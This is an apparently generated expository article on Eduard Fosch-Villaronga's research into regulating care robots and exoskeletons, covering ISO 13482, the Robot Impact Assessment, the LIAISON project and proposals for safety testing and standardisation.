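# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga's research on regulating robots and AI

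## Care robots and the law: the problem and the 2019 book

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga is a legal scholar who studies how law should govern robots and artificial intelligence, especially machines that help care for people. He works at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. In 2017 he completed a joint international doctorate in law, science and technology, coordinated by the University of Bologna. He then held research posts at the University of Twente and Queen Mary University of London. He joined Leiden in January 2019, according to the university's *Eduard Fosch-Villaronga becomes Assistant Professor at eLaw*. He later became associate professor and the centre's director of research.

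Much of his work concerns personal care robots, which are non-medical robots that help people directly in daily life, such as a servant robot or a wearable walking aid. He starts from the practical problem that the people who build these robots often do not know which rules they have to follow.

### The rules a robot maker meets

The EU has no law specifically for care robots, so a company that builds one must follow a patchwork of general rules. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, while directives require the states to pass national laws. Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan (2019), in *The Progressive Intertwinement Between Design, Human Needs and the Regulation of Care*, listed the rules for exoskeletons, which are robots worn on the body that support or move the wearer's limbs. The list included directives on product safety, liability for defective products, low-voltage equipment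 and electromagnetic compatibility, as well as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because an exoskeleton processes a lot of data about its wearer. The EU has since adopted a Machinery Regulation that covers robots as one type of machine, but *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a 2024 article, found that it does not fully regulate how people and robots interact.

Standards, unlike laws, are normally voluntary. A private body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), drafts requirements for a product, and makers choose whether to follow them, though a court may take them into account. A harmonised standard is a European standard that matches a particular EU law, and a maker who follows it may presume that the product meets that law. The presumption covers only that law, so a maker who carefully follows the wrong standard still hasn't shown that the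 product meets the law that applies to it.

Two documents matter most for care robots. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices*, first published in 2014, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, person carriers, and "physical assistant" robots, which include exoskeletons. Its abstract limits it to non-medical applications. The Medical Device Regulation, an EU law of 2017, sets safety and performance rules for devices with a medical purpose. On paper, a care robot falls under one or the other, depending on whether its purpose is medical.

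### One exoskeleton, two purposes

A pair of motorised legs might weigh 14 kilograms, support a wearer of up to 80 kilograms and climb stairs. A healthy woman of seventy-five could wear them to get about more easily, and a physiotherapist could strap the same pair onto a stroke patient who is learning to walk again. Both wearers would rely on the same motors and could fall from the same height.

In the first home, the machine is a personal care robot, and the relevant standard is ISO 13482, alongside general product law. In the clinic, it is a medical device, and its maker must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. A real example is HAL, an exoskeleton included in Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan's comparison, which is already on the market and comes in medical and non-medical models.

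In a 2016 paper, Fosch-Villaronga examined why a maker cannot simply read the definitions and choose a category. His slides for the paper, *ISO 13482:2014 and Its Confusing Categories*, start with the wording. ISO defines a personal care robot as one that contributes directly to people's "quality of life", excluding medical applications. But quality of life varies with age, culture and much else, and rehabilitation plainly improves it too. The standard also does not define "personal care". In ordinary English the phrase means help with washing, dressing and eating, which the robots in the standard mostly could not give.

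Real products fit the categories badly. Resyone, a care robot from Panasonic, was assessed as a mobile servant, although Fosch-Villaronga considers it a physical assistant because it helps a tired or elderly person move about. Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with dementia patients, is a medical device in the United States but not in Europe. One American project converts electric toy cars into vehicles for disabled children, but ISO 13482 excludes toys. ISO (2019) issued guidance on the scope of the standard, including how to tell personal care robots from other robots, so it evidently saw some need for clarification too.

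Under Article 1(3) of the Medical Device Regulation, a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet the requirements for both. Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan thought this seemed to bring every exoskeleton under medical law, whatever its purpose. That reading is broader than the text, which covers only devices that have both purposes. A maker who intends an exoskeleton only to help with daily life could still argue that the clause does not apply. The maker of the motorised legs above cannot argue this, because it hopes to sell to clinics as well as to private buyers.

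A maker that makes the wrong choice may spend money complying with one set of rules and remain liable under another, since ignorance of the law is no defence. The user may end up with a machine that nobody checked for the risks of its actual use. The slides also list lost income and lost trust as consequences. Some makers seek medical certification for a product that does not need it, because buyers can then get a discount. Fosch-Villaronga warns that certification also brings the legal duties of a medical device.

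In *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga quote a European Commission study on revising the machinery rules, which also found that overlapping laws create a risk of "applying the wrong piece of legislation" and so harming safety.

In the slides, he advised applying both ISO 13482 and ISO 13485, a standard for makers of medical devices. This is prudent, but it doubles the work, and two voluntary standards cannot settle which binding law applies. Five years later, in *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) asked policymakers to clarify which types of healthcare robot count as medical devices. They warned that otherwise people will use robots in new ways without the right safeguards.

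### What the book argues

*Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, which Routledge published in 2019, widens the complaint. Even a maker who finds the right safety standard will have dealt mainly with physical injury. According to the publisher's summary of *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, robots that deal with children, older people or disabled people can also invade privacy, suppress autonomy, misuse emotions and reduce contact between human beings. (His later work turns this into a wider definition of safety.)

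A policy paper from the same period, *Regulating Healthcare Robot and AI Technologies*, describes several of these harms. A robot that is always on can monitor everything an older person does at home. When people hand tasks to a machine, it may override their choices, as when an exoskeleton misreads the step its wearer intends to take. Dignity suffers when staff use robots on residents as though the residents had no feelings. Relatives may also visit less often if an older person has a robot companion.

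Fosch-Villaronga does not treat the loss of human contact as a reason to keep robots out of care. Someone who cannot lift a spoon may prefer a feeding robot to a carer, because it gives some privacy at mealtimes. He reports that nurses often say they would rather have a robot that makes the beds than one that talks to their patients. He also concedes that the time a robot saves does not always go to the patient. Most of these harms are predictions. According to the policy paper, researchers are still exploring the effects of such machines, so its list is better read as harms to check for than as a record of damage done.

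In the book, Fosch-Villaronga mainly criticizes how other lawyers had responded. He concludes that recent studies of law and robotics relied mostly on general principles, which are too abstract for personal care. For example, a designer who knows that a robot must respect autonomy still does not know how strong its motors may be.

Fosch-Villaronga makes this argument more fully in his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (2017). There he criticizes RoboLaw, a European research project that produced guidelines on regulating robotics. Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) presented the project's view that existing laws regulate any new robot from the moment it exists. Fosch-Villaronga can accept that view and still object, because applicable law does not help a designer who cannot identify it. He also faults the project for doing no field study and reaching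 vague conclusions.

Fosch-Villaronga also disagrees with a group of researchers who drafted a green paper on robot law in 2012. They mapped existing legislation first and then applied it to examples. They argued that starting from individual robots would overlook some legal issues, fragment the problem, hide what robots have in common, and take too long. Fosch-Villaronga answers that only concrete cases show how a machine works and what goes wrong with it. He thinks breaking up the problem helps because each risk can then be matched to the law that covers it, and he adds that nobody can know what two robots share without studying both. In reply to the objection about time, he argues that users should not bear the risk of a hurried analysis.

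His reply about time is the least convincing. He grants that case-by-case analysis is slow, and a large manufacturer can cope with the delay far more easily than a start-up with one prototype. His argument about what robots have in common is stronger. ISO 13482 covers both exoskeletons and robotic wheelchairs, but an exoskeleton moves with the wearer's muscles while a wheelchair carries a seated passenger, and they fail in different ways.

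### The Robot Impact Assessment

The book recommends a risk-based approach rather than principles. A developer examines a particular robot, identifies what could go wrong with it, and reduces those risks, using a procedure called the Robot Impact Assessment. Fosch-Villaronga based it on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and on privacy impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for some uses of personal data. Privacy assessments cover only privacy, but a care robot may also threaten its user's balance and dignity, so he wanted one procedure to cover all three.

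The thesis has four steps, and the book has a fifth because it treats the search for the applicable rules as a separate step. In the thesis, Fosch-Villaronga illustrates each step with ExoKool, an imaginary exoskeleton for older people that he put together from three real research projects.

**Context.** The developer first describes who will use the robot, where they will use it, and what technology surrounds it. ExoKool is used in RoboGym, a gym for older people that is also imaginary. The gym has 345 registered members with an average age of 65; 27 are overweight and 40 are taller than 185 centimetres. The trainers have taken a general safety course but have no training with exoskeletons. Members may bring their own machines and download their personal settings from the cloud.

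The next step, the **robot description**, covers the machine's parts and abilities, how closely it interacts with the body, and how far it acts by itself. ExoKool straps onto the legs, estimates the movement its wearer intends, and carries it out. According to Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan, it suits people between 160 and 190 centimetres tall who weigh less than 80 kilograms. It takes both these limits and the membership list to see that some members are probably too heavy for the machine and a few may be too tall.

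**Applicable framework.** RoboGym offers exercise, not rehabilitation, so ISO 13482 applies to ExoKool, along with product safety and liability law. The GDPR also applies, because the gym's server monitors how members use the machines and several suppliers share the data. Medical law could still become relevant if a member recovering from a stroke brought a rehabilitation exoskeleton, which is a medical device, to the same exercise class.

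**Risks.** The developer lists feared events, ideally with help from users and lawyers. The thesis groups them under eight headings: safety, consumer robotics, liability, user rights, autonomy, dignity, ethics and justice. In one of its scenarios, a gym member called Paola is in class when her walking pattern changes, she becomes afraid of the machine, and her heart races. She leaves to get water, climbs four stairs without difficulty, and falls on the way down.

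ISO 13482 would not have prepared the developer well for Paola. For exoskeletons that strap onto the body, its specific guidance concentrates on instability while the wearer puts the machine on or takes it off. It treats collisions with walls and other obstacles as not applicable, although ExoKool's navigation system could steer the wearer into one. Liability is also hard to assign if a gym machine fails while running settings that a member downloaded. Some harm may appear only after months of use, and a wearer with little feeling in the legs may not notice it building up.

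**Mitigation.** The developer can avoid each risk, reduce it, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it. The thesis concentrates on reduction. The EXO-LEGS researchers, whose project is one of the real ones ExoKool draws on, limited their machine to 30% of the physical force so that a wearer could overpower it if it failed. Fosch-Villaronga doubts that even this is low enough for someone who is tired or frightened. The 2019 specifications let ExoKool supply up to 60%, which would weaken the protection considerably.

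Some remedies create new risks, so Fosch-Villaronga describes the assessment as a process to repeat. Extra sensors would help an exoskeleton detect obstacles but would also slow its response. Cloud computing could make up the delay, but the exoskeleton would then depend on a Wi-Fi connection and more personal data would circulate.

HiBSO, a hip exoskeleton from the Swiss technical university EPFL, has its emergency stop button on the wearer's back. Fosch-Villaronga and Özcan accept that such a button satisfies the rules, but they doubt that a user with a health condition would be able to reach for it. Pressing it also wouldn't stop the robot's data processing. They propose a second, "virtual" stop that would shut down the processing too, for example after a hacker breaks in.

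The exercise works well as a demonstration because it identifies problems that neither a list of principles nor ISO 13482 would have brought to a designer's attention. But Fosch-Villaronga made up both the robot and the gym, and he asks engineers to double-check some of his technical detail. The exercise cannot show that a busy developer would find the same risks, or that the finished robot would hurt fewer people. Engineers are also least prepared for the legal steps. Fosch-Villaronga acknowledges this in the thesis and recommends that developers and lawyers do the assessment together.

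A deeper limit is that the Robot Impact Assessment sometimes measures a robot against current law. If that law is out of date, a robot can pass the assessment and still be dangerous. Fosch-Villaronga later raised this problem himself in a paper with Drukarch and colleagues, though about legal analysis in general and without naming his own method. They observe that lawyers traditionally start from existing rules and apply them to the technology, and that such approaches "often presume that the existing laws and norms suffice".

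A developer whose robot does not fit the rules may change the robot, risk breaking the rules, or negotiate with regulators to change the law. The thesis suggests collecting the gaps that assessments uncover and sending them to the competent authority, but it does not establish who would collect them or why an authority would act on them. A later project, LIAISON, set out to build this channel between developers and regulators.

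## LIAISON: asking robot developers what is wrong with the rules, 2018 to 2023

Developers who try to comply with the law learn which definitions do not fit their robot and which of its hazards the rules omit. Regulators could use this knowledge, but they have no formal way of receiving it. Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018), in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, argued that robot governance lacks a "backstep mechanism" to coordinate the people who develop robots with the people who write the rules. They proposed an iterative regulatory process in which the assessments developers make before anyone uses a robot would inform the reviews lawmakers make once a law is in force.

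### The 2018 process

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) describe the process in *D2.5 LIAISON Lessons learned and evaluation report*. It starts when someone sets out to develop a new robot or a new use for one. The developer carries out a Robot Impact Assessment, which includes checking the robot against existing law, and then decides whether and how to go on. The results and the decision go into a shared data repository, where other developers can learn from them.

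If the assessment shows that a rule hinders the robot, regulators consider changing the rule, on their own initiative or at someone's request. They draft a basic proposal and examine its effects in a second procedure, the regulatory impact assessment. Those results also go into the repository, so developers can see the pros and cons of a possible change before lawmakers adopt it. Once the law changes, the next developer checks a robot against the new version.

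This might help with a feeding robot, for example, which may combine a robotic wheelchair, an industrial arm and a feeding function. Existing rules cover wheelchairs and industrial arms, but Drukarch and colleagues point out that the combination is hard to classify. Under the 2018 process, the first company to build one would record the problem so that the next would not have to rediscover it.

The repository gives developers a place to send such problems, something Fosch-Villaronga's thesis had lacked. But regulators still decide whether a problem calls for a new rule, so a full repository would not guarantee a better law. Others had proposed new bodies to oversee the field, including a European agency for robotics and AI that the European Parliament suggested in 2017. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch offer their process as a working method for such bodies, "if they were ever to exist".

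### COVR and its Toolkit

LIAISON, short for "Liaising robot development and policymaking", tested part of the process. According to Leiden University's *LIAISON*, the project ran from 2020 to 2021 with EU funding that came through COVR, a larger European project on the safety of robots that share a space with people. COVR gave grants to smaller projects that served its aims.

COVR had built the COVR Toolkit, an online compliance tool that helps developers find and follow the rules for their product. A developer selects a field, such as healthcare or agriculture, and a kind of robot. The Toolkit then lists relevant laws and standards and helps with risk assessment and safety tests.

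LIAISON proposed that information should flow both ways between developers and the bodies that write the rules. A developer would first use the Toolkit to look up the rules. The project would then collect the problems that developers and others had found with those rules and report them to the bodies responsible. If a body changed a rule, the new version would appear in the Toolkit and the process would begin again. Drukarch and colleagues suggest that other compliance tools, such as the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI, could be used in the same way.

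They also found faults in the Toolkit itself. It covered few types of robot and had no channel for feedback. It did not separate directives from regulations or explain how voluntary standards relate to binding law, so a newcomer could not tell from it what was compulsory. COVR may have been cautious because telling a company exactly which laws applied to its robot would come close to giving legal advice.

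Regulators can also learn from sandboxes, schemes that let companies try out new products under supervision. Drukarch and colleagues consider sandboxes and compliance tools compatible, but they see an advantage in the tools because developers can use them long before there is anything to test. A designer who cannot work out which category a robot belongs to could report the problem while still designing it.

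### What the researchers did in 2021

Fosch-Villaronga worked on LIAISON with Hadassah Drukarch, a colleague at eLaw. They chose three standards: ISO 13482 on personal care robots, IEC 80601-2-78 on medical robots for rehabilitation, and ISO 18497 on highly automated farm machines. They started by reading earlier evaluations of these standards, and discussed their first results in three meetings with representatives of ISO and the European Commission. They then prepared online surveys, some about faults in the standards and one about whether LIAISON was useful.

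In *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) describe how they looked for survey respondents. Two European networks, one for healthcare robots and one for agricultural robots, helped distribute the surveys, and the researchers advertised them on Twitter and LinkedIn. In March 2021 they presented the project at European Commission workshops on the safety of autonomous robots. In April they held their own online workshop at the European Robotics Forum, a large annual meeting of the robotics community, and put the survey questions to the audience as live polls. They stored the survey data in a shared Google Sheets file.

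Few people filled in the surveys. Some of the officials had predicted this, and the researchers concluded that people in the field are busy, receive too many surveys and do not see the value of answering them. The workshops went better because participants could react to one another. The 2018 process could have the same problem as the surveys, because a repository is useful only if developers contribute to it, and most of them would not complete a survey of 14 questions.

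Drukarch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods deviated somewhat from the model. The biggest departure was that the Toolkit collected no data, although LIAISON set out to learn whether compliance tools could generate data for policymakers. The data came from surveys, polls and conversations instead. The project therefore showed that researchers can gather useful complaints by asking for them, which is a more modest result than showing that a compliance tool can do it.

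### Faults in the three standards

Some developers found ISO 13482 valuable and easy to follow, while others wanted better guidance and more concrete examples. The developers thought its language and layout were clear, but that the sections on protective measures, safety-related control systems, and verification and validation could be improved.

The lack of a definition of personal care, which Fosch-Villaronga had criticized in 2016, came up again. One respondent worked on exoskeletons that counted as physical assistant robots under the standard, and she did not know whether she also had to follow the Medical Device Regulation.

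Drukarch and colleagues also identify a problem in how ISO 13482 treats robots that make their own decisions. The standard requires a maker to ensure that a wrong decision does not cause an "unacceptable risk of harm", and suggests making decisions more reliable or limiting their effects. But it does not define an acceptable risk or give criteria for recognizing one. Two makers of similar servant robots could reach different conclusions about the same hazard and both believe they had complied. A single threshold would be hard to write for machines as different as a servant robot and an exoskeleton, but the standard could list the factors a maker should weigh.

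It also gives little guidance on particular groups of users. Workshop participants generally thought that it should consider children, older people and pregnant women, who differ in body size, reaction time and understanding of what a robot is doing. A force that an adult tolerates may injure a child, so some limit values would have to differ. A representative of the ISO group working on the revision agreed that specific users needed more guidance. Drukarch and colleagues report that a revised version from 2020 made no such change. They probably read a draft, because a European document of January 2022 still cites the 2014 edition.

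For rehabilitation robots, the main difficulty is validation, which means showing by measurement that the safety functions work as intended. Developers found little information on simple tests they could run during development, and what existed was scattered across several standards, none of which explained how to carry out the measurements. Most workshop participants said that step-by-step test protocols gave them clear and valuable help.

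Another problem was that the harmonised standards for medical devices matched the older Medical Device Directive, not the new Regulation. Drukarch and colleagues expected few or no suitable harmonised standards between May 2021 and May 2024, so makers could not count on the usual presumption that following such standards meant they met the law. Much of their account comes from a 2021 review by Jule Bessler and colleagues, so it relies less on LIAISON's own respondents than the findings on personal care do.

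ISO 18497 covers large autonomous machines for field work but leaves out small agricultural robots. Workshop participants could not agree on whether robots fit the definition of agricultural machinery. The person in charge of standards at the agricultural network told the researchers that no safety standard addressed agricultural robots.

Their makers must still comply with general machinery law, at the time the Machinery Directive. It forbade unexpected movements near a person, which is awkward for a robot that starts up by itself. An operator may be legally responsible for a robot in a distant field and so must be able to put it into a safe mode at any time. Developers borrowed harmonised standards from other industries and documented their own risk analysis for whatever those standards did not cover.

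Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policymakers*, list two further technical gaps in ISO 18497. The standard sets no requirements for how detection systems should perform in harsh weather, although a farm robot may have to spot a person through rain or fog. It also does not make clear which sensors count as sensitive, which affects whether the machine may touch a person.

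### What the survey numbers can support

The researchers pooled the survey answers with those from the workshop polls. The table gives the main results as they reported them. As a check on the arithmetic, the last column gives a number of respondents that would produce the published percentages.

| Question | Answers | Stated respondents | A total that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a link between robot development and policymaking? | No: 28%. Yes, but too complex: 38%. Yes, but too complex and not open enough: 21%. Only between developers and standards organisations: 7%. Yes: 7% | 27 | 29 |
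| What is your experience with standards? (several answers possible) | Use several for my devices: 70%. My robot fits no category: 45%. Do not know if my robot is a medical device: 40%. Do not know the difference between a standard and a regulation: 10% | 26 | 20 |
| Have you used a standard before? | Yes: 77%. No: 23% | 33 | 30 |
| Is LIAISON worth pursuing? | Yes: 79%. Yes, but not necessary: 13%. No: 8% | 22 | 24 |
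| Is five years too long between revisions? | Yes: 40%. No: 60% | 15 | 15 |

The samples are tiny, and only the last set of percentages fits its stated total. If 20 people answered the second question, nine had a robot that fitted no category and eight did not know whether theirs was a medical device. Their problem is real, but a regulator cannot use these figures to estimate how common it is among European robot makers, especially because the respondents came largely through networks already in contact with the project and included academics and policymakers.

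Pooling the survey and workshop answers may explain some of the mismatches. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch acknowledge that the number of respondents varied between questions and that the total is hard to establish. Someone who filled in the survey and then attended the workshop may also have answered twice. The workshop results alone differed from the pooled ones. Leiden University's *eLaw engages the European robotics community* reports that 15% of the workshop audience said the link to policymakers was missing and 85% said it existed but was far too complex.

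In answer to the first question, only 28% said there was no link, while 66% said there was one but that it was too complex, too closed or too narrow. These answers do not confirm that the link is missing, although the policy brief presents them under a heading about "confirming the missing link". The difference between a missing link and a flawed one may not matter much to a start-up with no legal department, but it matters for the remedy, because simplifying an existing link may do more good than building a second one. The researchers themselves mention the high cost of taking part in standardisation, and they note that ISO welcomes user groups without actively inviting them.

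The finding that 79% thought LIAISON worth pursuing is also hard to interpret. As the report prints it, the answer they chose combined "yes" with the statement that no link currently exists. Someone who liked the project but thought a poor link did exist had no good option.

### How often should a standard change?

ISO reviews its safety standards every five years. LIAISON's findings support a shorter cycle. A standard that may start to cover small weeding robots in several years does not help a company building one today. ISO also does not have to publish a new edition within five years. For example, the 2014 text of ISO 13482 was still current in January 2022.

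Yet nine of the 15 people who answered did not think five years was too long, and the workshop participants had good reasons for caution. Some fields have too few experts active in ISO to revise standards faster. It also takes time to learn how well a standard works, and participants did not want revisions based on "single-case experiences". They argued that people depend on a standard because it is stable, so frequent updates could make it a less reliable framework for safety. Manufacturers that have just redesigned a product to meet one edition will also not want a new one soon.

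The worry about single cases applies to LIAISON, since it collects reports from individual developers. A repository could partly address this by holding reports until several companies had described the same fault. Participants also thought that the right interval between revisions depends on whether a field has settled, which seems the most sensible position. A stable standard is of little use to developers whose robots it doesn't cover. For robots it does cover, ISO can publish guidance between editions without changing the requirements, as it did for ISO 13482 in 2019.

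### Did any rule change?

Drukarch and colleagues conclude that their model has proved valuable for governing robots, but they base this entirely on the opinions of the people they consulted. Participants said the idea was good, and the ISO representative said cooperation could be very useful. The policy brief is more cautious in one place, where it describes LIAISON's exact usefulness for standardisation as "difficult to express" at that stage.

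Evidence that the process works would be a new clause in a standard or law that resulted from a developer's complaint. Neither the 2021 reports nor the 2023 article identifies one. In 2021 the researchers planned to open their spreadsheet to policymakers "in due time". Two years later they described recommendations based on it, but still wrote about resulting policy changes in the future tense.

LIAISON's most likely practical effect is Fosch-Villaronga's contribution to CEN Workshop Agreement 17835, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published in January 2022. Interested parties draft and approve a workshop agreement through a less formal process than a full standard requires. Fosch-Villaronga was one of the agreement's 17 named developers. On its LIAISON page, his research group describes his contribution as a result of his work on LIAISON and COVR.

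The agreement gives guidelines for testing robots that work close to people. When CEN-CENELEC (2021) announced the draft, it called the agreement's cross-domain character a cornerstone of the approach. A tester starts from a safety skill, such as keeping a safe distance or limiting the range of movement, rather than from the robot's legal category. An industrial arm that must stay out of a worker's space and a rehabilitation arm that must not overstretch a patient's limb both need to limit their range of movement, so one test can serve for both.

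CEN's *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (2022) describe such a test. The tester picks a point on the robot, holds it still for at least a second, then moves it towards a target inside or outside the permitted zone. The tester repeats this with other starting points and targets, and tries to push the robot into forbidden areas. The robot passes only if the point never leaves the permitted zone.

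This is the kind of instruction that rehabilitation developers said they lacked, and it could help a company whose robot falls between categories. The agreement also includes agricultural robots among the mobile robots it is meant for, although its worked example for mobile robots is for indoor use. But the agreement is only informative, so it sets no safety requirements and does not replace the tests that standards require. It is also not an official CEN standard. It covers only mechanical hazards, even though it cites an article that Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote on why safety involves more than that.

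The agreement's connection with LIAISON's findings is also weak. CEN invited participants on 26 March 2021, before LIAISON had held its workshop at the European Robotics Forum. The safety skills came from other COVR research, and the main bibliography lists no LIAISON report. The agreement shows that COVR's research on testing led to published guidance and that Fosch-Villaronga contributed to it, but not that anything a developer told LIAISON changed a rule. In two other projects, PROPELLING and SAFE and SOUND, he looks to robot tests for evidence that rule-makers could use.

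## Safety standards and evidence from robot tests, 2019 to 2026

Evidence from robot tests could be used to write standards or laws. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019), in *Robots, standards and the law*, compared the two and concluded that neither works well alone. Engineers can apply standards, but these usually reflect the interests of industry. Laws have democratic backing and protect a wider range of interests, but they are often too abstract to apply.

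### The case for and against private standards

The main argument for standards is that companies that build robots know more about them than legislators do. A standard can turn that knowledge into specific requirements for a robot's shape, movement or energy supply. Standards also work across borders, even where governments cannot agree on a treaty. A state that adopts an existing standard does not have to draft its own rules.

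Fosch Villaronga and Golia give examples of what happens when lawmakers lack this expertise. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It also proposed that users should be able to undo a robot's last action, which works in a word processor but not after a robot has spilled hot soup. Industry influences laws as well as standards. Starship, an Estonian company that makes delivery robots, helped Virginia write its law on them, which gives a delivery robot on a pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian.

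The main objection to standards is that companies can afford to send people to committee meetings for years, while patients' and consumers' groups usually cannot. Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo, in *Experimenting with Competing Techno-Legal Standards for Robotics*, add that standards bodies have little incentive to consider minorities, because they need agreement only among the participants. Standards are nominally voluntary, but a company may have to comply with them to enter a market or win a public contract. ISO also charges for copies, so patients have to pay to read the standards that protect them.

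Fosch Villaronga and Golia want to combine the two systems. Two of their proposals, a shared repository and a say for developers when lawmakers review a law, follow the 2018 process. They also propose attaching legal consequences to standards and codes of conduct. For example, a court could accept compliance with a standard as a defence only if the people the standard affects had helped to write it.

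That would give ISO a strong reason to invite patients. But it would also punish the wrong party, because a start-up that had carefully followed ISO 13482 could lose its defence because of a committee it never sat on. They also suggest that governments publish "shaming lists" of companies that follow no standard or code, which might push companies towards the industry-written standards that the article criticizes.

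### A wider meaning of safety

In *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Martinetti, Chemweno and colleagues, including Fosch-Villaronga, propose a definition of safety that goes well beyond physical injury. Their examples come mainly from workplaces, but most also apply to care.

They start with interaction between people and robots. A robot arm that shares a workspace with a person can hit them, and the more freedom AI gives the arm, the harder it is for the person to predict its movements. A robot can also harm people without touching them, for instance if working with it requires them to sit in an awkward posture all day.

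The psychosocial dimension covers stress, fear and misplaced trust. Someone who works alongside a robot that never needs a break may feel pressure to keep up with it. A certified exoskeleton can still frighten its wearer, and a frightened person walks differently, so fear can become a physical hazard too. (The article's summary lists this as a separate dimension, while the main text treats it as part of social interaction.)

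Cybersecurity matters because many robots send heavy computing tasks, such as speech recognition or navigation, to the cloud. Every connection is another place where the system can fail or an attacker can get in. Martinetti and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how far an attacker could use a robot's software to affect the people around it.

The temporal dimension concerns harm that appears later, such as an injury from an exoskeleton that makes its wearer's muscles work abnormally. A robot that learns from experience or receives a software update may also stop behaving as it did when an inspector approved it.

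Finally, the societal dimension includes robots' effects on jobs and skills. Hospital staff who rely on a robot may gradually lose the ability to work without it, and may not notice until the manufacturer discontinues it.

The wider definition is most convincing for cybersecurity and delayed injury, where the problem lies in the machine and its maker can address it. It is less clear what a product standard could do about job insecurity, which depends mostly on employers and labour law. Psychosocial harm falls in between. Martinetti and colleagues describe ways to measure it, including stress questionnaires and sensors that track a worker's pupils, but recognize that such measurements raise ethical problems. An employer could use data collected for workers' safety to identify those who are slowing down.

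ISO's general guide on safety, written with the International Electrotechnical Commission, used to define harm as "physical injury" or damage to health. The drafting group deleted "physical", partly so that the definition could include unreasonable psychological stress. But designers still have no common guidelines for building psychosocial safeguards or checking that they are sufficient.

### Two reviews of ISO 13482

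In 2023 Fosch-Villaronga, Calleja, Drukarch and Torricelli published a systematic literature review of how ISO 13482 deals with exoskeletons for the legs. They considered the standard an important step, but found that it does not address safety "sufficiently and comprehensively". *Laying down the rules for safer wearable robots*, a summary from the EU's research information service CORDIS, lists the areas that need improvement, including the standard's scope, its definitions of hazards, and its treatment of gender and psychological effects. Leiden University's *New publication ERC StG Safe & Sound* (2023) adds age to the factors that influence whether a person can use a robot safely.

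The 2014 text partly acknowledges that users differ. According to Fosch Villaronga and Golia, it says future editions might include fuller numerical data for children, older people and pregnant women. Until then, a manufacturer could certify an exoskeleton without checking whether a pregnant woman can wear it.

The review's main recommendation is a separate standard for each category of robot. ISO 13482 covers such different machines that makers cannot tell how much protection each one needs, and a standard for physical assistant robots alone could be more precise. The review also recommends that everyone involved with a robot share responsibility for its safety.

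A literature review can show that a standard omits a hazard, but not how often that hazard injures anyone. Giving every category its own standard, as recommended, would also make manufacturers depend even more on the category boundaries that Fosch-Villaronga has called confusing since 2016. He would need to fix the definitions first, and his team has since been working on them.

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, had examined the same standard from pedestrians' point of view. They argue that ISO 13482 implicitly assumes that a street has the same hazards as a home or an office. In public, however, robots meet crowds, people who expect strangers to keep a certain distance, and some who misbehave, for instance by blocking a robot to see what it does. None of these people chose to use the robot, and the standard lacks requirements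 to protect them.

Salvini and colleagues would accept either an amended ISO 13482 or a new standard for public spaces. Both reviews describe the standard as too general, but one proposes dividing it by type of robot and the other by place. An exoskeleton worn at a railway station would fall under both schemes, so adding requirements for public places to the existing standard seems simpler than asking the exoskeleton's manufacturer to reconcile two new standards.

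### From a hazard to a requirement

Drafters who know that a standard omits a hazard still need information to decide what to add. PROPELLING, short for "pushing robot development for lawmaking", explored whether robot testing facilities could supply it. Its funding came through EUROBENCH, a European project that built testbeds for walking robots, including one for lower-limb exoskeletons at Los Madroños Hospital in Madrid. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues spent two weeks experimenting there.

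Calleja, Drukarch and Fosch-Villaronga (2022), in *Harnessing robot experimentation to optimize the regulatory framing of emerging robot technologies*, discuss three hazards that testbeds could help regulators address: fear of falling, instability after a collision, and abrupt protective stops. In a protective stop, an exoskeleton halts to prevent harm but may throw its wearer off balance, so regulators need to know when stopping is safe.

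Even a light bump might make a person walking in an exoskeleton fall. Without the machine, someone bumped on the shoulder would take a quick step to the side, but the exoskeleton continues the forward step it had predicted. The 2014 standard doesn't cover collisions for this kind of machine.

In a testbed, she could wear the exoskeleton and a safety harness while a machine pushed her with a known force, from several directions and at different points in her stride. Sensors would record how far she tilted and whether the harness had to catch her. She would then repeat the trial without the exoskeleton, since some people would lose their balance anyway. In a hypothetical test of 20 volunteers wearing the exoskeleton, 19 recover from a gentle push but only 12 from a stronger one. Without the exoskeleton, 18 recover from the stronger push.

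These invented results would suggest that the exoskeleton makes strong pushes more dangerous. A new requirement could specify the push that wearers must be able to withstand, or require the motors to give way when the sensors detect a sudden sideways force. To set the limit, someone would still have to decide whether 12 out of 20 is acceptable, and LIAISON had found that ISO 13482 gives no criteria for acceptable risk.

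In *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*, robotics researchers tried a similar sequence for collisions with bystanders. They first identify where a robot would strike a person, then estimate the injuries, and finally recommend changes to the robot's design and controls. They call the method preliminary, but it shows that deriving design advice from a hazard is feasible.

### Testing the standard itself

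The push test measures a robot, but in *Towards experimental standardization for AI governance in the EU*, Prifti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024) propose testing standards too. "Experimental standardisation" means trying out a standard before adopting it to see what effects it has and whether it achieves its purpose. They apply the idea to harmonised European standards for AI, arguing that the people who draft them lack democratic legitimacy and knowledge of a new technology. They expect experiments to supply some of that knowledge and to make the standards more legitimate by improving both the drafting process and its results.

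A standards body could give the draft requirement on pushes to some exoskeleton makers, let others use the old text, and compare the machines they build. The trial might show that makers pass the test by making their exoskeletons heavier, so that wearers tire sooner and fall for that reason instead. A push test on an existing robot would not show this.

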